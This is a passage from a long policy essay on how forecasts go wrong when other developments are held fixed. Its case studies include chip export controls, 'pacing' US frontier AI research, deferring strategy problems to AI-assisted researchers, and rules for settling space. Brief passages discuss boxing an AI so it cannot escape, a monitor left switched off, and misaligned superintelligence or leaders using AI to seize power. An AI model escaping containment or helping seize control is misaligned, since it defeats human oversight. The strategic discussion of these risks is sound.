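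The new rule is already affecting cloud companies. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's findings, reports that they have delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI business since November 19, and that Chinese labs may respond by training their models at home and running them overseas.

### How the controls change China's plans

A Chinese company that can't count on buying American chips has a stronger reason to buy Chinese ones. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to pursue full self-reliance in chips and to get more out of each chip. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* reports that Beijing adopted a $295 billion plan for AI infrastructure in 2026.

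China's own chip production is still small. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with US production of about 6.89 million. Many smuggled chips are probably weaker than a B300, but if SemiAnalysis is right, smuggling has given China more computing power than Huawei will add this year. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China will make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if the US keeps enforcing its controls poorly, and by the late 2030s if enforcement becomes strong and covers key equipment.

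The controls caused only part of China's effort, because its government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022. But any extra effort they cause undermines the plan for built-in safeguards. American officials could require a location check in an Nvidia chip but not in a Huawei chip, so the more the controls drive China away from American hardware, the fewer chips in China will carry American safeguards. A government that wants a worldwide cap in ten years should count this as a drawback of cutting off sales today.

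A shortage of chips also encourages developers to find methods that need less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention in early 2025 with a strong model that had needed relatively little. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, replied that more compute was still an advantage, since a country that has it can train larger models and run more experiments. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds little evidence that Chinese models are more efficient than American ones, because improvements made in one country soon reach the other. That is reassuring for anyone who wants the US to stay ahead, but it makes a dangerous capability harder to keep rare, because a method that Chinese engineers invent to cope with scarce chips also helps everyone else who has few chips.

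Another way to save compute is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a better one. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have consistently stayed a few months behind because their developers repeatedly distill the latest American ones. The steady gap is weaker evidence than the institute suggests, since competitors who read the same research and buy chips at a similar rate could also stay a constant distance apart. But OpenAI has described increasingly sophisticated distillation of its models, and chip controls do little to stop it.

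### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the numbers that training produced. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in hacking ability. These figures all understate the gap with the real frontier, because the leading companies have stronger models they have not released.

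If, as assumed above, chip stocks triple and efficiency improves threefold every year, a developer's effective compute grows ninefold a year. From compute alone, a country with a ninth of the leader's compute would then be a year behind, and one with a fifth would be about nine months behind. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), estimates that the US has about seven times China's compute and a lead of six to nine months. Under these assumptions, that much compute should give a lead of nearly eleven months. Distillation, theft and published research could explain the difference, but the assumptions are too rough to show that the difference is real.

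The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what export controls have achieved. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that they make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. At ninefold growth, that is equivalent to a delay of about two and a half months. The project also notes reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. If both figures are right, lower spending explains more of the gap than higher prices do. However, some of the low spending may result from the controls, because they limit which chips Chinese companies can buy.

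A lag of a few months matters most for dangerous abilities. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi's training, but the model still scored 81 percent on a hacking test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). People who download the model don't need to train anything, so no training threshold applies to them. They need only enough chips to run it, so the rapidly falling cost of running AI matters more at this stage.

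### What chip controls can still do

Suppose governments agreed to cap every training run at 10²⁶ operations and could enforce the cap. Models would still improve, because developers would keep finding better methods. But progress would be threefold a year, from efficiency alone, instead of ninefold, from efficiency and extra chips together. Since 3⁴ = 9², advances that would have taken two years would take four. Halving the speed of progress in this way could be very valuable.

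Automated research could cancel the slowdown from a cap on the compute used in individual training runs. If AI systems doing research made methods improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, capped models would improve as fast as uncapped models had before. A government that wants to slow frontier AI progress therefore also needs to limit the compute companies use for experiments.

A cap is much worse at keeping a fixed capability out of everyone's hands. If AI that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, compute controls can keep it rare for a few years, but not permanently. That delay is useful if people use it to stockpile vaccines or screen orders for synthetic DNA. Aguirre's plan also caps the compute for running AI, which would help against models that have already spread. But a terrorist may need only one copy of a model, which takes few chips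 to run.

Chips also limit how many copies of an AI model people can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to virtual employees, and argues that a country with ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many, even if its rival's models are just as good. The country would lose this lead only if its rival also obtained the chips.

### Whether the US can afford to slow down

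*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for Forethought, builds on this argument. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that companies use for it, while they continue to sell and use AI. Parrack argues that the US can probably accept this slowdown because its real advantage is having about nine times China's compute, not its lead of a few months in research.

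One leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, by Parrack's estimate, and this might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The advantage in speed is smaller than the advantage in compute because researchers can't do everything at once. These figures are close to a square-root rule:

Speed advantage ≈ √(compute advantage)

If the rule holds, the US lab could cut its research compute to the Chinese lab's level and still keep its lead. Work that would have taken ten months would take about nineteen, leaving nine extra months for safety and security. If the lab instead kept twice the Chinese lab's research compute, the work would take about thirteen months and its lead would keep growing.

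US labs could use the compute they saved for other work. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the US has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. The US then has 8.5 units left for everything else, which is 17 times what China has left, a figure Parrack also gives. This assumes that the US uses only half a unit in total. If three American labs each used that much, the ratio would still be 15.

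Parrack adds that pacing may slow development less than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A slower pace would also give companies time to protect their models from spies, which matters because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it overnight.

These arguments depend on the compute advantage lasting, and estimates of its size vary. The AI Futures Project estimates that China has about 15 percent of the world's AI compute and that countries other than the US and China have 10 percent, which leaves the US with five times as much as China, not nine. China might also pool its compute in one project. If three equal Chinese labs did so, the American lab's advantage would drop from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and its research would be only about 8 percent faster than theirs. A paced American lab would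 then lose ground unless American companies pooled their compute too.

Parrack takes such objections seriously, and Forethought summarizes the main danger as "double whammies, like pacing while export controls fail". Either problem alone might be tolerable, but together they would mean that the US had slowed its research just as China was getting the chips to speed up. The recent evidence of smuggling makes this danger more than theoretical. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* similarly criticizes the belief in Washington that the US could "lock in" its advantages in chips and cloud computing.

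However, if Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling American models, as the America First Policy Institute believes, slower American progress would slow them too, because they can't distill a model that doesn't exist. People who say both that China only copies and that the US can't slow down because China would overtake it need to explain how a copier would get ahead. *America First*, an essay prompted by the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, therefore asks whether the US could pace AI progress without China's agreement.

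Pacing of this kind would not need new chips. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring each company to devote, say, 70 percent of its compute to running models for outside customers and 25 percent to safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for secret work on capabilities. Auditors with access to the company would check the split. They wouldn't have to decide whether a given project was really safety research, because companies would gain little from advancing capabilities in work their competitors could read.

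Parrack's case seems persuasive for a moderate slowdown that the US can reverse, as long as someone keeps measuring how many chips China has. It is weaker for a long slowdown, because both the compute ratio and the effect of compute on research could change.

### When governments and tools are not ready

Someone who dismisses compute governance as hopeless because of today's governments and tools is also judging it in isolation. The chips lack safeguards, smugglers evade the rules, and no worldwide agreement is in sight, but these conditions can change. In January 2026 Washington was loosening its controls and leaving Chinese companies free to rent chips abroad. By November it had restricted the renting, and political support for slowing AI had grown far beyond what Aguirre could count on in 2025.

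The missing steps may still not follow. BIS is taking comments on its November rule until January 2027 and could weaken it, and US policy has changed direction several times since 2022. Rather than plan on a treaty that requires China to accept American devices in its chips, it makes more sense to look for preparations that would be useful even if the politics went badly. A reliable location check would help enforce existing export controls even if governments never agreed on anything else. Auditing how companies divide their compute would help with almost any domestic rule.

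The long lead times are a reason to start early. In the chip-stock example, a three-year delay let the unguarded chips train 27 times as many models of today's level, and no later agreement could undo this without tracking down the old chips. Governments can decide within weeks to use a safeguard if the hardware is already in place. If they wait for political agreement before paying for the engineering, most of the chips they want to control may already be in use without the safeguard.

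## Leaving problems to later and better-equipped people

It helps to start early on chip safeguards because engineers and factories need years to put them in place. But if AI will soon do much of the world's research, people could leave some hard questions that mainly need thought until AI can help, and spend their own time on problems that can't be postponed.

The proposal to leave problems to later, better-equipped people avoids the mistake of imagining that people in 2040 will face the problems of 2040 with the tools of 2026. But it can lead to another mistake, which is imagining that they will have better tools without the dangers those tools bring.

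### The case for waiting

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the example of drug discovery to show that postponing work is sometimes right. If AI is about to transform the field, a chemist who now spends years searching for drugs by hand will help only the patients who need those drugs before the AI arrives.

By one estimate, human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the number of AI researchers that companies could run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold. This is because each year running an AI researcher takes a tenth as much computing power, and companies have 2.5 times as much computing power to run them. If these rates continued after AI was doing as much research as people, AI would be doing about 24 times as much as people a year later and more than 500 times as much after two years.

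Later researchers will also be closer in time to the problem. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* lists nearsightedness as one factor in deciding when to work on a risk, since work done decades ahead may be aimed at the wrong target. More people will be paying attention to AI by then, and they may have better tools. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* describes possible tools such as a search box that answers questions about the future as well as the best human forecasters, a program that lays out a plan's likely consequences, and an automated analyst that makes it obvious when powerful people are acting out of self-interest.

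In February 2026 some AI strategy researchers proposed a strong version of this reasoning, in which people should assume that a question about the later stages of AI can wait unless there is a positive reason to work on it now. By "later" they meant after the world's capacity for strategic research has reached 100 times today's, which they guessed would take about five years but might take 1.5 to 15. On this view, designing a legal system for living alongside superintelligent agents can wait, but people should already be working out which of today's checks on power will fail as AI takes over more of government.

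A critic accepted the reasoning but thought it led to a weaker conclusion. Let p be the chance that later researchers do at least 100 times as much work on a problem before anyone needs the answer. If each extra hour is worth less in proportion to the hours already spent, work done now keeps only about 1 percent of its value when that happens:

Value of working now = (1 − p) × full value + p × 1% of full value

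At a p of 50 percent, work done now on a late problem keeps about half its value, but the best project on a late problem could easily be more than twice as good as the best project on an early one. At 90 percent, the work keeps about 11 percent of its value. Suppose 100 researchers face two equally important problems, one of which might be able to wait. On the same assumption about returns, they should put 33 people on that problem if p is 50 percent and 9 if it is 90 percent. Both allocations are considerably larger than the low-effort first attempt at postponed questions that the proponents had allowed for as a hedge.

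Much depends on p, and the critic found it hard to put p above 90 percent for most problems. The company with the best AI might not use it for this work or let outsiders use it. AI might become superb at engineering long before it is any good at philosophy. People might also need the answer early, because a new idea takes time to win support. The evidence on automated research supports the critic's point about engineering and philosophy, since models do best on problems with a clear score and strategic problems rarely have one.

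One of the proponents replied that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that the world would have far more capacity for thinking about space strategy by the time anyone went to the moon. They would have been right. States agreed on the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, a little over nine years after the first satellite and two years before the first moon landing. Work on space strategy from 1750 would not have helped them much.

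But somebody in 1750 who left all of space to posterity would have overlooked missiles. Better-equipped people were in time to deal with the moon, but they were late to control missiles. Soviet engineers had designed the rocket that launched the first satellite as a nuclear missile, and the superpowers did not agree to limit such weapons until 1972.

Governments had nine years between the first satellite and the Outer Space Treaty to negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological progress of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. At that pace, those nine years become eleven months, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. If human thinking doesn't speed up too, the effect is like living through the same century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

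The proponent's other reply seems stronger. Work on a late problem matters mainly in futures where AI help fails to arrive, so it makes more sense to ask what the work could achieve in those futures than to apply a general discount. A good idea might make a large difference in them, or nothing might help much. It may also be possible to make AI help more likely to arrive in time.

### When a problem cannot wait

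MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view, held by some people who expect superintelligence, that alignment is the only thing worth preparing for. These people reason that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, making all other preparation irrelevant, while an aligned one will solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse do agree that a few problems, such as nanotechnology, probably come late enough to leave mostly alone for now.

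Leaving a problem to later can fail if the danger arrives before the help does. A head of government or the leaders of an AI company might use moderately capable AI to seize lasting control of a country. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power if it took orders from them.

An opportunity can also disappear before the danger arrives. AI companies still depend on machine learning researchers, who could jointly refuse to work for any company or government that crossed certain lines. The employees who signed the open letter on pacing AI in July 2026 used some of this influence, but researchers will lose most of it once AI can do their jobs, which may be soon.

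Precedents matter because early rules tend to last. Governments are now settling norms and laws on autonomous weapons, and these could affect how far countries build up drone armies later. A country that already has such an army will presumably be harder to persuade to accept limits.

Other preparations take years, however good the advice. The winner of the 2028 US presidential election will normally hold office until January 2033, and even an excellent AI adviser can't bring the next election forward. Anyone who wants responsible people in charge when superintelligence arrives has to start well before then. Physical defenses also take time to deploy. AI can speed up the design of a system for detecting new pathogens more easily than its installation in every large airport.

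Finally, people may be unable to agree impartially once they know who stands to gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise now that whichever wins a race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it, but after the race the winner has no reason to sign.

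A small calculation shows how the chance of a deal fades. Suppose each country values a share of the world's resources by its square root, so that the first tenth is worth far more than the last, and suppose the loser of a race gets nothing. Then a country will accept a deal if:

Guaranteed share > (chance of winning)²

At even odds, each side will settle for anything above 25 percent, so there is plenty of room for a bargain. If the United States has a 90 percent chance of winning, it will hold out for more than 81 percent, and if it has a 99 percent chance, for more than 98. A deal is still possible, but the weaker side stands to gain less and less from it. American companies already have several times China's compute, so some of the time for reaching an equal bargain may have passed.

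The promise also has to be believable. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this is very difficult and hope that AI can help, perhaps by verifying that each side's automated forces obey the treaty. That hope conflicts with the rest of the argument, because the countries need to sign early and the means of enforcing the treaty may come late.

### Who should work on what

According to Forethought, people today have a comparative advantage in working on the earliest changes AI will bring, because only they can work on those, while later changes can be left to later people. They can also predict the early changes better than the later ones, and AI labor is less likely to far exceed their work on them.

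Forethought concedes that this doesn't settle the matter, since small changes will tend to come before big ones and some big ones need an early start. The critic's formula gives a rough idea of when a later change is big enough to outweigh the advantage of working on earlier problems. If there is a 90 percent chance that later work will swamp today's, a late problem has to be about nine times as important as an early one, and equally tractable, before it deserves the next hour of work. Some late problems may well pass that test, since a permanent dictatorship would be more than nine times as bad as most things AI is likely to do in the next two years.

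Ord also considers course setting and serial depth. A young field is easier to point in a good direction, and some work has to be done in sequence, so extra workers can't shorten it much. Both favor an early start on at least part of a late problem. Doing some of the work also makes it easier to hand over, just as knowing how to do a job makes it easier to hire someone for it.

### Speeding up the helpful tools

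People who worry that help will come too late can try to make it arrive sooner. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose speeding up tools that help people see what is coming, reach agreements, or deal with a particular risk. An AI negotiator could look at both sides' secrets without revealing them. An AI arms inspector could check a weapons site and report only whether the owner was keeping to the treaty.

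Developers can speed up such a tool by collecting training examples or writing a test of how well it works. They can also build software around an existing model that improves its results, and persuade AI companies to set aside chips for the work. Sometimes the obstacle has nothing to do with AI, and the best contribution is a decent user interface or a trusted name. A small group can do most of this without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous application often requires wide agreement.

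Forethought expects companies to build most valuable things soon after they become possible, so it doesn't expect to bring any important tool forward by decades. The gain might be only weeks for the most profitable tools, but many months or even years for neglected ones. When AI is improving quickly, a few months could be enough for a protective capability to arrive before the danger it protects against. Forethought recommends that around 30 percent of people working on existential risk focus on bringing such tools forward now, and thinks more than half could easily be right later. Those shares are guesses, but the basic case for the work seems good.

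Coupling can undermine this plan too. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) discusses the concern that speeding up an application might speed up AI in general. The risk is probably smaller for a collection of past negotiations than for a new training technique. The tools can also do harm directly. A small clique could use good coordination tools to gain and keep power, and a tool for making unbreakable commitments would be very useful to an extortionist.

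A more ordinary problem is that the people who need the tools may not use them. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* points out that the British prime minister's office set up a forecasting operation and later disbanded it. Two of the usual explanations are that a public track record threatens powerful people and that leaders want advice on what to do rather than predictions. Getting a tool six months early doesn't help if officials then ignore it for a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best models available to the public. Changing the rules on which models they can use might get them help sooner than building a better model would.

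A reader of Forethought's sketches who had experience with scenario planning replied that much of its value comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future together. If those people let a machine do the planning, they may get a good report but lose the skill of doing it themselves.

### Rules for settling space

Space looks like the ideal problem to leave for later. Nobody is about to settle another star, and the world will probably know far more before anyone tries. But "space" covers several questions with very different deadlines:

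| Question | Who can work on it | With what tools | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use orbits, lunar sites and asteroids? | Diplomats and space lawyers now | Today's AI models, where governments allow them | The next round of agreements, perhaps 2027 |
| May anyone send probes to settle other stars? | The same people, who could adopt a temporary ban | Today's tools to write it, better monitoring to enforce it | Before the first probe leaves |
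| How should people divide the stars and galaxies? | Later people | Much better AI advice | Before the ban ends |

The earliest question meets several of the conditions for not waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, citing United Nations plans for a conference. The last significant agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. The balance of power is also shifting. In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, reported on a discussion of why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. In Forethought's *Our research*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse think there is about an 85 percent chance that growth in space will give the first mover a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5 percent chance that it will allow a decisive strategic advantage.

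Someone who leaves these problems to the better-equipped people of 2040 assumes that space will still be empty when those people get to it. But the AI that gives them better advice will also design rockets and run robot mines, so much of space may already be taken. Territory gained through better technology can stay in the same hands for centuries. Russia grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbors, and it still holds most of the land.

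Forethought's argument from comparative advantage gives the right answer here if people apply it to the date of the decision. Settlement of other stars comes late, but the decision whether to allow the first probe could come much earlier, and nobody could call the probe back. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement that such missions need broad international consensus. They think states might find this unobjectionable because so few people in space law are thinking about it.

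Waiting would lose very little. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a probe would take about 30 billion years to get to most of the reachable galaxies, so a ten-year ban adds about one part in three billion to the journey. But whoever goes first could gain a great deal, because a settled star system seems easy to defend and the original division of territory might last indefinitely. Launching would also be easy for an advanced civilization, since sending a one-kilogram probe to each of 10 billion galaxies takes less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. A single government or company could therefore defeat the ban's purpose by breaking it.

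Better tools would help mostly with that second question. Only tools that nearly exist already could affect a 2027 conference, and delegates would need permission to use them. There is more time to develop AI that could monitor launches or inspect spacecraft without leaking their designs, and having it a year sooner might determine whether a ban is enforceable. But people would still have to negotiate the ban in the meantime.

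Deciding how to divide the galaxies can wait. Delaney and Taylor, also in Forethought's list, propose that every probe carry a superintelligent AI that would enforce a narrow set of laws wherever it settles and copy itself into any further probes. Working out now how to build such an AI is probably a poor use of time. It is more useful to recognize that someone would have to install it before launch, because this means the ban should not simply expire after a fixed number of years. If the ban expired before good AI advice was available, anyone who was ready could launch.

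MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest rules on resources in space that take effect only later, for instance when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. This would let states sign while nobody knows who will be ahead. But the Outer Space Treaty lets any country leave on a year's notice, and a country that turned out to have nearly all the rockets might do so just as the rules began to constrain it. A new treaty would need a much longer notice period, and other countries would need some way to penalize leaving.

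## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases range from freight rates in 1890 to the ownership of distant galaxies, but in each, an estimate can go wrong by holding too much fixed.

| Case | Conclusion in isolation | Most important omission | Effect on the conclusion | Evidence for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | The US economy of 1890 would have lost little without them | Factories and migrants respond to freight costs | The loss grows several-fold | Good records, but the total depends on a model |
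| Brain emulation | Emulation is the safest route, so push for it | Brain research may produce neuromorphic AI first | Could turn a benefit into a harm | Mostly argument, and brain maps have given AI little so far |
| AGI | Prepare for AGI to meet today's institutions | Weaker AI changes the economy and politics first | Changes which preparations are useful | Strong on the changes so far, weak on whether a threshold lies ahead |
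| Interpretability tools | A good tool would catch dangerous models | Developers gain other checks, and can use the tool to improve models | Shrinks the benefit, and reverses it only if AI arrives many months sooner | Some documented cases, but nobody has measured the total |
| Automated alignment researchers | Safety arrives years early | The same AI speeds up capability research | Safety may arrive late, though later still without them | Several experiments, but no direct comparison of the two fields |
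| Compute governance | Chip controls can keep a capability rare | Methods improve while unguarded chips pile up | Permanent control becomes a delay | Good on the trends, poor on what governments will do |
| Leaving problems to later people | They will have better tools, so wait | Some dangers and deadlines come before the tools | Reverses for some problems and stands for others | Historical comparisons and rough guesses |

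In five of the six AI cases, the omission weakens a hopeful conclusion, probably because those five began as proposals, and people tend to propose technologies they like. In a set of cases drawn from warnings, the omission would probably weaken a pessimistic conclusion more often.

### Why the kind of omission matters

Research toward emulation could produce a dangerous technology before it produces an emulation. Spending more on the same program doesn't help, because it makes both results more likely. A funder has to find a part of the research that reveals little about how to build the dangerous technology, as Bostrom hoped scanning would, or else not fund the field.

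Funders have no such part to choose in automated alignment research, because the same skills serve both fields. They can influence only how companies use the AI and how many people do the alignment work it does badly. Interpretability tools partly share this problem.

People's reactions matter most in the cases of AGI and compute governance. No one can learn by studying chips more closely whether Beijing would accept American safeguards, or whether Congress will act on what voters said about AI in November. These reactions are hard to predict, but people can influence them, unlike the speed of light or the wiring of the cortex.

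An omission that changes the sign of an effect is more serious than one that changes only its size, but a change in size can also reverse a decision, because money spent on one project is not available for another. Suppose a safety tool appears to cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and the same money spent elsewhere would cut it by 1 point. If other safeguards reduce the tool's benefit to half a point, the tool still helps, but the money is better spent elsewhere.

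The advice can also stay the same when the forecast reverses. Automating capability research can make safety arrive late instead of early, but a company that is going to automate capability research anyway should still automate alignment research.

The evidence is best for railroads and chips, where the omissions change the size of an effect. The most dramatic reversal, in which a push for the safest kind of AI produces the least safe kind, has some of the weakest evidence. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but there is reason to expect this pattern, because showing that a project will backfire usually requires predicting what other people will do with a discovery nobody has made yet.

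### Precursors that people can bypass

*Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), the transcript of a talk by Drexler, recommends thinking of AI as a process that moves forward from the present, so that whatever people imagine has to emerge from that process or make sense within it. This is good advice, but people can follow it and still be wrong about what will emerge.

Gwern's *Technology Forecasting* describes one way this happens. Pessimists picture a technology as a single series of steps, find a step that looks very hard, and conclude that the technology will never work. But inventors need only one route that works. They can go around a hard step, approximate it, or redesign the system so it no longer needs the step. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material at once, because each had formidable problems and only one had to succeed.

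Suppose that there are five independent routes to a technology, each with a 20 percent chance of working. Then:

Chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 67%

A critic who examines only the best-known route will put the chance at 20 percent.

Gwern's argument about whether a technology will arrive also bears on what will arrive before it. Swedenborg was right that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a light and powerful motor. But in 1783, 120 years before the Wrights flew, a balloon built by the Montgolfier brothers carried two men over Paris without a motor. Anyone who expected motors to change the world before people could fly would have been wrong, because the motor was a precursor of the airplane, not of human flight in general.

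A precursor is therefore a dependable warning only if every practical route to the technology requires it. Gwern compares two ways of producing a highly optimized human genome. Iterated embryo selection requires turning stem cells into eggs or sperm and back again over many generations, and there is probably only one effective procedure for this. The other way is to build the whole genome from scratch, for which chemists and biologists have many competing methods. A government that wanted warning of embryo selection could watch for a single breakthrough in stem cells, but to get warning of genome synthesis it would have to watch a whole field.

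Relying on a protective precursor is risky when a dangerous technology can be developed without it. If three routes to the technology are equally likely and only one requires the protection to exist first, that requirement provides a one-in-three chance of having the protection in time.

The argument has limits. Most of Gwern's examples are technologies that succeeded, and routes that share a bottleneck are not independent. If all five routes above need the same material, and researchers have a 30 percent chance of learning to make it, the overall chance of success is at most 30 percent. Gwern accepts that a law of physics can rule out every route at once. In the essay's example of a bad argument, a critic of cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later) multiplies a 10 percent chance of dying in a hospital by a 10 percent chance of prompt preservation, and so on, until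 the result is close to zero. But people can be preserved after dying elsewhere, so failing at one step does not mean failing altogether. A sound objection would show that the information in a brain is lost within minutes or hours of death.

Institutions can be bypassed as well. Drexler's *The Bypass Principle* (2025) gives the example of a manufacturer that refuses to reorganize around AI. Its customers care about the parts it delivers, so a new company that delivers the same parts can replace it without anyone reforming it. Work that isn't tied to a place can move to a country whose laws allow it. Some of these obstacles are useful, as Drexler concedes: "Obstacles to achievement have also blocked folly." Anyone relying on a regulator to hold back a dangerous product should therefore consider whether its makers could sell it from another country.

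### The unknown delay after capable AI

Even if AI that can do expert research arrives soon, nobody knows how quickly physical technologies would follow. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI discusses the common claim that they would follow within a few years. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, for instance, thinks that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly light speed within a year or two.

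Epoch finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very fast once it did all AI research. But hardly anyone has worked out how difficult the physical technologies are. Some people point out that fruit fly populations can double in days. This shows that physical things can multiply quickly, but it is little evidence of how fast factories could. Epoch could think of only one public analysis that combines a detailed engineering design with explicit assumptions about AI. In it, Damon Binder designs a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labor and finds that the system could double in size within weeks.

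An invented example shows how wide the range is. Suppose people would need 20 years to develop a technology, 12 for thinking and 8 for building and testing. AI that thinks 100 times as fast cuts the total to slightly over 8 years. If AI also makes building and testing eight times as fast, the total falls to slightly over one year. At that point, thinking even faster would save little time, and people know least about how fast the building and testing could go.

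This uncertainty affects any argument based on the order in which technologies arrive. A long delay would give people years between the design of a new weapon and its use, but it would also hold up the detectors and vaccines meant to stop it. If either the weapon or the defense needs much less physical work, it could arrive years before the other, even if AI designed both in the same week.

### Precursors that nobody uses

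People who worried about AI used to spend a lot of effort on "boxing", which means keeping a powerful AI off the internet so that it can't escape. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* includes an admission of having missed the possibility that companies would connect increasingly capable systems to the internet themselves because it was profitable. According to one reply, however, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had already described in 2015 the incentive to deploy AI and concluded that boxing would be of limited use.

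Boxing was possible all along, just as OpenAI had a working monitor in July 2026 that nobody had switched on. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warns that people assume adoption will "just happen" once a technology works. In his experience, making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

This seems to conflict with the Covid forecasts, which went wrong because they left out how strongly people would react, an error that another commenter on the same essay calls "sleepwalk bias". But somebody who stays home during an epidemic gets most of the benefit personally, while a company that keeps its best model offline loses customers, and most of the benefit goes to other people. A forecaster can reasonably expect people to stay home without being told of any plan to do so. Keeping a model offline usually requires a law, a customer who insists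 on it, or a disaster bad enough to change what the company wants.

### Long chains of effects

People who look for indirect effects can find as many as they like. Interpretability research might do harm by speeding up AI, which would leave less time to prepare. But speeding up AI might also help, because powerful systems would arrive while chips are still scarce, which would make takeoff slower and easier to manage. Both arguments are plausible, and adding more steps to either could reverse its conclusion again.

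Suppose that each link in a chain has a probability r of pointing in the direction its author thinks, and otherwise points the other way. The conclusion then has the right sign if an even number of links are reversed. For n independent links:

Chance that the conclusion has the right sign = (1 + (2r − 1)ⁿ) / 2

If each link in an argument has an 80 percent chance of being right, the conclusion of a two-link argument has a 68 percent chance, because two errors can cancel out. The chance falls to 61 percent with three links and 54 percent with five, which is barely better than a coin toss. Bostrom's reconstruction of the argument for starting nanotechnology research immediately has about four links, so it deserves little confidence unless somebody can show that each one is much more than 80 percent reliable.

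The formula leaves out the size of each effect, and real links are rarely independent. It still gives a reason to prefer one or two links with direct evidence, such as a probe that already improves a training run, over a long chain of links without such evidence.

### When judging in isolation is good enough

An isolated estimate has the right sign when the omitted effects total less than the direct effect or point the same way. In the vaccine program example, the direct effect was five extra years of protection, and the omitted effect was that the viruses arrived eight years sooner. If the program had brought the viruses forward by only one year, the isolated estimate would have been slightly too high but still led to the right decision.

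Small changes usually pass this test, provided their side effects are proportionally small. A hospital deciding whether to buy a better brain scanner doesn't need a theory of what neuroscience will do for AI, though a foundation that pays for a tenth of the world's brain mapping probably does.

Holding today's world fixed is also reasonable if a technology will arrive very suddenly. If AGI came next month from a secret project, most institutions would be the ones we have now, and few people would have reacted in advance. But that AI could still do capability research, find flaws in software and design weapons, so a forecaster who ignored the precursors to AGI would still need to account for these abilities.

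The isolated method is at its best as a first estimate of whether a technology could matter at all. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. His equation, in modern form, is:

Speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Escaping the Earth takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometers per second. Burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of roughly 4.4 kilometers per second, so a rocket would have to start at about 13 times its final mass, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity on the way up. With gunpowder, whose exhaust speed is roughly 1 kilometer per second, the ratio would be about 73,000. These ratios don't depend on the politics or industry of 1903, and nobody could have used the rocket equation to predict that the first rocket to reach space, 41 years later,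 would be a German weapon, the V-2.

Epoch's other example is Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed about 19 years early that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world. Clarke was right that they would be useful, although he wrote before the transistor was invented and expected crews to live on board. Epoch admits that it picked successes and that the record might look much worse if it included every failed attempt. Even so, somebody had to do these calculations before it was worth asking what would come before such rockets and satellites, or who would build them.

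### Questions to ask, with brain-computer interfaces as an example

These questions can be put to any argument that begins "What if we had X?":

1. Who could bring X about or speed it up, and what would happen if they didn't?
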